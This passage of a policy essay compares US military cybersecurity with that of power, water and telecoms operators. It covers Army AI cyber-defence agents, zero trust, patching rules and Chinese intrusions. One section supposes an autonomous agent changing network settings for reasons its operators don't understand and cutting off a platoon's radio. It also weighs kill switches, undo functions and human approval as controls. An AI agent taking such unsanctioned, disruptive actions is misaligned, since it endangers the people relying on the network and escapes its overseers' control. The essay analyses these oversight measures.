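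A second effort, Project Griffin, would let agents act faster. The agents would read data from sensors across the Army's networks and respond to attacks automatically, for example by changing firewall settings or installing patches. The Army asked for a complete record of the agents' actions, a master kill switch and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). The Army received more than 100 proposals and picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, according to Harper's *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (2026).

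The Army also wants agents that attack. Experts have warned that such an agent may reach its target by a route nobody expected (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*).

### An agent that cuts off a platoon

Stanton supports automation as long as staff know what an agent is doing. He described an infantryman in a firefight whose radio depends on the network. An agent might cut off the soldier's communications by changing a setting for reasons that the network's operators don't understand. "That's an unacceptable risk," Stanton said. He suggested first testing an agent's actions on a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the network.

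False alarms make his worry realistic. Suppose agents examine a million network events a day, of which ten belong to real attacks. If they catch all ten but wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest, they will raise about 1,000 false alarms, and about 99% of their responses would disrupt legitimate users. A unit under fire is especially likely to look suspicious, because it suddenly sends more data, changes frequencies and moves its equipment.

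The kill switch and the undo function help only partly. The kill switch stops an agent from making more changes, but the radio stays disconnected until somebody reverses the change that cut it off. The undo function can restore the setting once someone knows which change caused the trouble, but the platoon may be unable to report the problem without its radio. Neither can make up for a call for artillery that failed to get through during a ten-minute outage.

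*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, has proposed judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these criteria, an agent could safely lock a clerk's laptop at headquarters, since this affects one person and is easy to reverse. A person should decide whether to block a radio gateway near the front, because that action fails most of the criteria.

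Requiring approval there need not slow the defense much. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took over five hours, and an officer who needs ten minutes to check a proposed block uses about 3% of that time. But approving all 1,000 daily responses would take 167 hours of work a day, so the Army has to reserve human review for the few actions that could affect troops. The last steps of an attack may take only seconds, so the agents could have advance permission to respond to those in a limited way, such as making mission files read-only until someone investigates.

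### Attack and defence where patching is slow

Chismon thinks that AI currently favours attackers. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt usually has few consequences. A defending agent rarely gets a signal that it has prevented an attack, and its mistakes can shut down the systems it is protecting. He concludes that automated defence is not ready to rely on, although his agency is developing it.

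Defenders have advantages that his argument leaves out. They can use AI to search for flaws before a product is released, with access to the source code, which attackers often lack. This could make new software considerably safer. The Army's planned Project Gatekeeper would use AI to check suppliers' software in isolation before it joins the network (Lawrence, 2026, *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*). The AI Security Institute has also used models to find configuration mistakes in its own cloud, and the results were more conclusive when people put more work into the search.

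A known flaw leaves a weapon exposed until someone installs the patch. The average number of known, unpatched flaws equals the rate at which people find them multiplied by the average time each one stays open. If researchers find five a month in a ship's software and each takes seven months to fix, the ship has about 35 unpatched flaws at any time. If AI raises the rate to 50 a month and the delay stays the same, it has about 350. To get back to 35, the Navy would have to cut the delay to about three weeks.

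After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Warships at sea usually can't do this, though office networks often can. AI could help test a ship's patches faster, but it can't get the ship back to port sooner to install them or make a 20-year-old processor run new software.

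For the next few years, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders when the targets are older weapons and the depots and contractors that support them. The two sides are more evenly matched on cloud platforms and new software. An enemy may still struggle to reach a weapon with few connections or to obtain a copy of its software. The best use of the Army's AI agents may therefore be to find the routes of attack that lead to its oldest equipment, so that technicians can block those routes at computers they can patch.

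## How defence security compares with that of power, water and telecoms

Power companies, water utilities and telecoms operators share many of the military's security problems. Their equipment may be decades old, they depend on outside suppliers, and they can't easily shut a system down to repair it. US bases also buy electricity, water and phone service from them, so an enemy might delay a drone's takeoff by attacking a utility instead of the air force. The military and these civilian operators differ most in who makes their rules and what happens when they break them.

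| | US military | Civilian operators in the US and EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The Pentagon, within limits set by Congress | Governments and regulators; for the US power grid, an industry body whose rules a federal agency approves |
| Who checks | Mostly officials of the same service, plus Pentagon testers and Congress's auditors | Outside auditors for large power companies, often nobody for small US water utilities |
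| Penalties | Loss of permission to run a system, or damage to a career | Fines, which for the most important EU operators can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Reporting of breaches | Inside the military, and to Congress in some cases | Within an hour for serious incidents on the US grid, within 24 hours in the EU, voluntary for many other US operators |
| Isolation | Separate networks for secret data; many weapons have no internet connection | Protected zones around important grid controls; some small utilities' controllers are open to the internet |
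| Speed of patching | Sometimes days in a cloud, often months for a weapon | About ten weeks to patch important grid systems or write a plan; often no fixed limit elsewhere |
| Age of equipment | Decades for many ships and aircraft | Decades for many pumps, turbines and their controls |
| Staff vetting | Security clearances, which cover finances and foreign contacts | Identity and criminal-record checks for access to important US grid systems, varying rules elsewhere |
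| Tolerance of downtime | Fairly high in training, very low in combat | Very low for the service as a whole, higher for one computer if the operator has a spare or manual controls |

### The Pentagon judges its own systems

The official who warned about the Army's new command software was working under the Risk Management Framework, which the Pentagon adopted in 2014 from NIST's rules for civilian agencies. Under the framework, a system could receive an authority to operate for up to three years. Monitoring was supposed to continue throughout, but Sivesind (2025) describes periodic checkpoints and manual paperwork in *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management*.

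On 24 September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which replaces its risk management framework. The Pentagon said the old framework had been "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025). The new construct's five phases are design, build, test, onboard and operations. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* says it emphasises automation, continuous monitoring and resilience. The construct does not replace the certification scheme for suppliers.

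Continuous monitoring suits a cloud platform, which can report its settings every few minutes, but is much harder to apply to a missile in a bunker. The construct also leaves the Pentagon to judge its own systems, and automation does not make officials more willing to refuse a project that a general wants.

Britain's Ministry of Defence made a similar change in 2023. Previously, a security official accredited each system before use. Under the new Secure by Design approach, the senior person responsible for a programme also answers for its cyber risk throughout its life. That person knows the programme well but also wants to deliver it on time, the same conflict of interest that makes contractors' self-assessments unreliable.

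Unlike the Pentagon, Britain's Ministry of Defence can be fined by an outside regulator. In December 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, fined it £350,000 after staff emailed Afghans eligible for relocation to Britain and left all the addresses visible. This revealed the details of 245 people who might have been in danger from the Taliban.

A much larger leak led to no fine. In February 2022 someone at the ministry sent a spreadsheet with the details of nearly 19,000 Afghan applicants to people outside the government. The ministry found out in August 2023 and went to court, and until July 2025 a judge's order barred the press from reporting either the leak or the order itself. The secrecy had a serious purpose, since publicity might have led the Taliban to look for the list, but it also kept Parliament and the public from judging the ministry's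 security for almost two years. Publicity probably gives a ministry a stronger incentive to protect data than a fine does, because a fine only moves public money from one part of the government to another.

### One commander's "dirty data"

The Pentagon and the military services have until 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027, to reach what they call target-level zero trust. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy lists 152 activities, such as making an inventory of devices, and 91 of them make up the target level.

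Lieutenant General Stanton, who is responsible for defending SIPRNet, said in November 2026 that he wants zero trust to keep a corps commander's "dirty data" out of SIPRNet, but to leave the commander free to use that data within the corps if the battle justifies the risk (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*).

Suppose a partner country offers the corps live reports from its drones, but nobody has had time to check the computers that produce them. On a network that trusts everyone inside it, malware in one report could spread to users on other continents. Stanton's design uses microsegmentation, which divides the network into small compartments, so the commander can accept the reports inside the corps's own compartment. A security device inspects any data leaving that compartment, and other checkpoints allow or refuse each request according to the network's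 rules. Any damage from malware in a report should therefore stay within the corps.

This protects everyone else better than it protects the corps, whose guns and drones share a compartment with the malware. The inspection may catch hostile code, but a properly formatted report with the wrong coordinates looks like any other. Users elsewhere therefore need to see where each report came from, so they can give less weight to the partner's unchecked reports.

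The design is also difficult to run. Stanton said it was "a dream" to expect a combat command to manage such a network without training. It still depends on keeping intruders out of the control plane. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that, after the Cloud One breach, experts described zero trust as a moving target with no final state. A service could complete all 91 activities by the deadline and still be easy to break into a year later.

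### Weapons come last

The 2027 deadline applies to ordinary information technology. For operational technology, slides by Resnick (2025), a senior adviser in the Pentagon's zero-trust office, give a "notional" date of fiscal 2030 for the target level and 2033 for a more advanced one. An opinion article in DefenseScoop quotes him as suggesting "fiscal [year 20]35 and beyond" for the operational technology in weapons.

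This equipment is hard to protect partly because defenders can't see much of it. The Association of Defense Communities' *Air Force Moving Forward with Zero Trust Cyber Policy from Pentagon* (2025) quotes a senior Air Force official as saying that operational technology systems are "typically not connected, so you can't see them every day". Officials also said the Pentagon lacked people with the right skills, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Pentagon struggling to address cybersecurity in weapon systems, critical infrastructure* (2024).

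Safety is another obstacle. A five-second login check hardly matters for email, but someone could be injured if an operator has to wait for it before using the emergency stop on a gun mount. Civilian and defence agencies published a joint guide to zero trust for operational technology in April 2026. According to the Pentagon's announcement, it covers such safety requirements and the gaps left by old equipment.

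Bernstein (2026) reported in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* that in early December 2026 the Pentagon was turning its attention to weapons, operational technology and old hardware. This shift is overdue. If weapons reach the target level in 2035, that will be 17 years after GAO reported how easily testers broke into them. The equipment is also becoming easier to reach because the military keeps connecting more of it to other networks, as officials warned in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Officials Emphasize Securing OT Systems*.

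### Strict rules for the grid, few for water

Among US utilities, large power companies have the most detailed cybersecurity rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Both can enforce the standards, with fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC imposed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations.

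The standards sort computer systems by how much their loss could harm the grid. Operators must put high- and medium-impact systems inside a protected perimeter and vet the people with access to them. A newer standard adds monitoring inside the perimeter for many of these systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025). Like zero trust, this monitoring addresses the risk that an intruder is already inside the perimeter.

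Most grid systems are classed as low impact and have fewer security requirements, but an enemy who disabled many of them at once could do serious damage. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) therefore approved extra controls for them. Operators will have to verify remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic.

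One commenter, Tammer Haddad, objected that operators would have to detect intruders but would have no deadline for responding to them. FERC declined to add one, noting that operators already need an incident response plan, but it encouraged NERC to work on response times. Haddad's objection is still a good one. Weapon testers found operators who ignored a warning light because it was always red, and merely having a response plan would not have helped them.

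Writing rules with the industry makes them more practical but is slow. NERC asked FERC in July 2024 to approve changes that would let operators run several virtual computers on one machine. FERC approved eleven revised standards in March 2026, and they take effect in April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

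US water and telecoms companies have much looser rules. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the order that October after several states and water associations sued. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that telecoms companies had a legal duty to secure their networks. It reversed the ruling ten months later.

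Congress passed a broader law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, in 2022. It will require operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. The final rule was due in October 2025 but was still under White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

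Companies have asked for a narrower rule and less duplication. A utility may already have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. The complaint about duplication is fair, because the people filling in the forms may also be the ones trying to remove the intruder. A single form for all the agencies would be a better remedy than exempting more companies.

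The EU's NIS2 directive covers 18 sectors, including energy, water, transport and health, but excludes defence and national security. It requires operators to manage their cyber risks, send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and only four met the deadline of 17 October 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *EU takes France and Spain to court over cybersecurity law delay* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the European Commission had taken Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's court. On paper, NIS2 is broader than anything in force in the United States, but an operator's duties depend on which country it is in.

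### Chinese hackers in a town utility and the National Guard

US bases depend on power, water and telecoms systems that private companies and local governments own. Dempsey and Grotto argue in *The Pentagon's Operational Technology Problem* (2025) that the readiness of US forces therefore depends on operational technology that is largely unregulated. Water systems' operational technology is less regulated than that of the large power companies.

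In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI said that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had broken into US communications, energy, transport and water organisations. It had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The group showed little interest in ordinary espionage, and the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement.

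Volt Typhoon spent more than 300 days in the network of the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people. The utility learned of the break-in when the FBI phoned in late 2023. The group also got into organisations on Guam, a US island in the Pacific with large air and naval bases. The Navy is the biggest customer of Guam's civilian power company.

Losing grid power would not immediately ground a base's drones. The Army, for example, requires its bases to be able to supply their critical missions with energy and water for 14 days. Outages caused by hackers have also been short so far. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, workers drove to the substations and restored it manually within hours. An attack that caused several failures at once would be more dangerous. A base's generators might run for two weeks,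 but its drones could still be delayed if the phone network failed and a supplier's fuel pumps stopped on the same day.

Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, is best known for breaking into US telecoms companies. It also "extensively compromised" the network of one state's Army National Guard from March to December 2024, according to a Department of Homeland Security memo quoted by Defense One (2025). The hackers copied the network's configuration and its traffic with Guard networks in every other state and at least four territories. The stolen data included administrators' credentials and network diagrams.

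Such files make the next break-in easier. Salt Typhoon stole configuration files from other organisations in early 2024 and later used at least one of them against another government agency, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS Warns Salt Typhoon Hack Could Expose National Guard, State Networks*. In 14 states, Guard units also work with fusion centres, where state and federal agencies share information about threats. A hacker may therefore get from a civilian network into a military one, or steal from the military the information needed to attack a state's utilities.

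The telecoms breaches matter to bases because much military traffic travels over commercial cables. Encryption hides the contents of messages, but an intruder in a phone company's network may still see which bases are exchanging unusual amounts of data. An intruder with enough control could also cut the connection.

### One flaw, two repair schedules

Suppose that on 1 March a manufacturer releases a patch for its network switches, fixing a flaw that lets anyone who can open a switch's settings page take control of the switch. A power company uses these switches in its control centre and substations, and a drone programme uses them in its 30 ground control stations.

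Under NERC's patching rule, the company must check for new patches at least once every 35 days, as Rosemond explains in *Security Patch Management*. It last checked on 28 February, so the next check is due by 4 April. If an analyst then decides that the patch applies, the company has another 35 days, until 9 May, to install it or write a mitigation plan, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2023).

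The control centre has a backup, so technicians patch the backup, move the operators to it and then patch the main system. The substations have no spare switches, so they must wait for planned maintenance in October. The company writes a plan to turn off the substations' settings page and watch the traffic until then. A senior manager can extend the plan's deadline, but the company must keep records that an auditor can inspect.

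The drone programme starts later, because the switches came inside a larger unit and nobody in the programme office knows about them. The contractor's engineers notice the problem on 1 April. The contract does not mention such repairs, and the two sides take until June to agree on who will pay. Testers find that the patch interrupts the drone's video, so the manufacturer changes the patch and they test it again. The authorising official approves it on 15 September. Technicians then update five stations a week and finish at the end of October.

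In this example, the substations and the drone stations get the patch at about the same time. The main difference is that before then, the company must decide by 9 May how to protect every switch the rule covers, and an outsider can check whether it did. The drone programme may take similar precautions, but that depends on its staff.

The drone programme may be the harder target even though it patches more slowly. Suppose an attacker is ten times as likely to reach the company's control centre as the drone stations in any given week, because suppliers connect to the control centre remotely. If each weekly risk is small, ten unpatched weeks at the control centre are then nearly three times as dangerous as 35 at the drone stations. The result would change if a supplier's laptop regularly connected to both.

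The grid rule has weaknesses too. According to NERC's *CIP-007-6*, it does not apply to operators with only low-impact systems, so a small company might have no deadline. An article on Energy Central complains that the rule is hugely expensive for the security it provides, because companies must process every patch within the same 35 days whether the flaw is dangerous or harmless. Ten weeks is also a long time, because attackers can study a patch as soon as it comes out.

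### Is defence better protected?

The military has several advantages over nearly every utility. It keeps its most sensitive data on separate networks and vets the people who use them. It has its own red teams and full-time network defenders, and it can draw on the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers. The utility in Littleton didn't know it had intruders until the FBI told it. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was open to the internet and reportedly still had its default password, 1111.

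The opposite case rests mainly on maintenance and accountability. Red teams found default passwords in weapons too, and the weapons' owners had far more money than Aliquippa. Stanton himself says the military has put off maintaining its networks for three decades. A large power company that misses a patching deadline can expect questions from an auditor and possibly a fine. A weapon programme that leaves 19 of 20 known flaws open, as one did, may face only a critical report that does not name it. Secrecy also makes it hard for Congress or the public to notice recurring faults. The Pentagon could keep the details secret and still publish how many serious flaws its programmes have left open for more than a year.

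The military is probably ahead of civilian operators in protecting secret networks and vetting staff, but behind large power companies in routinely maintaining operational technology. Small water utilities are likely worse off than either. The comparison is uncertain because military and civilian operators both discover many intrusions late. Salt Typhoon was in the Guard's network for about nine months, and Volt Typhoon was in Littleton's for about ten.

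### What each side could borrow

The military would gain most from copying the requirement to either install a patch or write a plan by a fixed date. Each programme would have to find out whether it has the flaw, decide what to do in the meantime and name the person who accepted the delay, but nobody would have to load untested software onto a missile. The Pentagon could avoid some of the grid rule's burden by setting shorter deadlines for flaws that attackers could use to reach mission files or weapon controls, and longer ones for the rest. It could not rely on severity scores alone, because attackers can combine several minor flaws.

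An outside inspector with security-cleared staff would also help. It would need the power to block a system's connection until the owner fixed any serious flaw, because fining the Pentagon would achieve little. Commanders would object to anyone outside the chain of command having that power in a war, so the law could let them overrule the inspector in writing. Utilities could also teach bases to practise working by hand, because a crew that has never started a fuel pump without its control computer may not manage it when the computer fails.

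Utilities could borrow the military's red teams, especially the kind that stay in a network for months, and its practice of dividing networks so that one careless supplier can't endanger everything. Large power companies can afford this, but a town utility with one or two computer staff cannot, and stricter rules alone would mostly produce paperwork. Haddad proposed regional security centres that would watch over many small operators. These would be worth public funding near major bases, where the military benefits. But a centre that holds the network diagrams and passwords of 50 utilities would be a very attractive target, as the National Guard's network was, so each utility should keep its own credentials.
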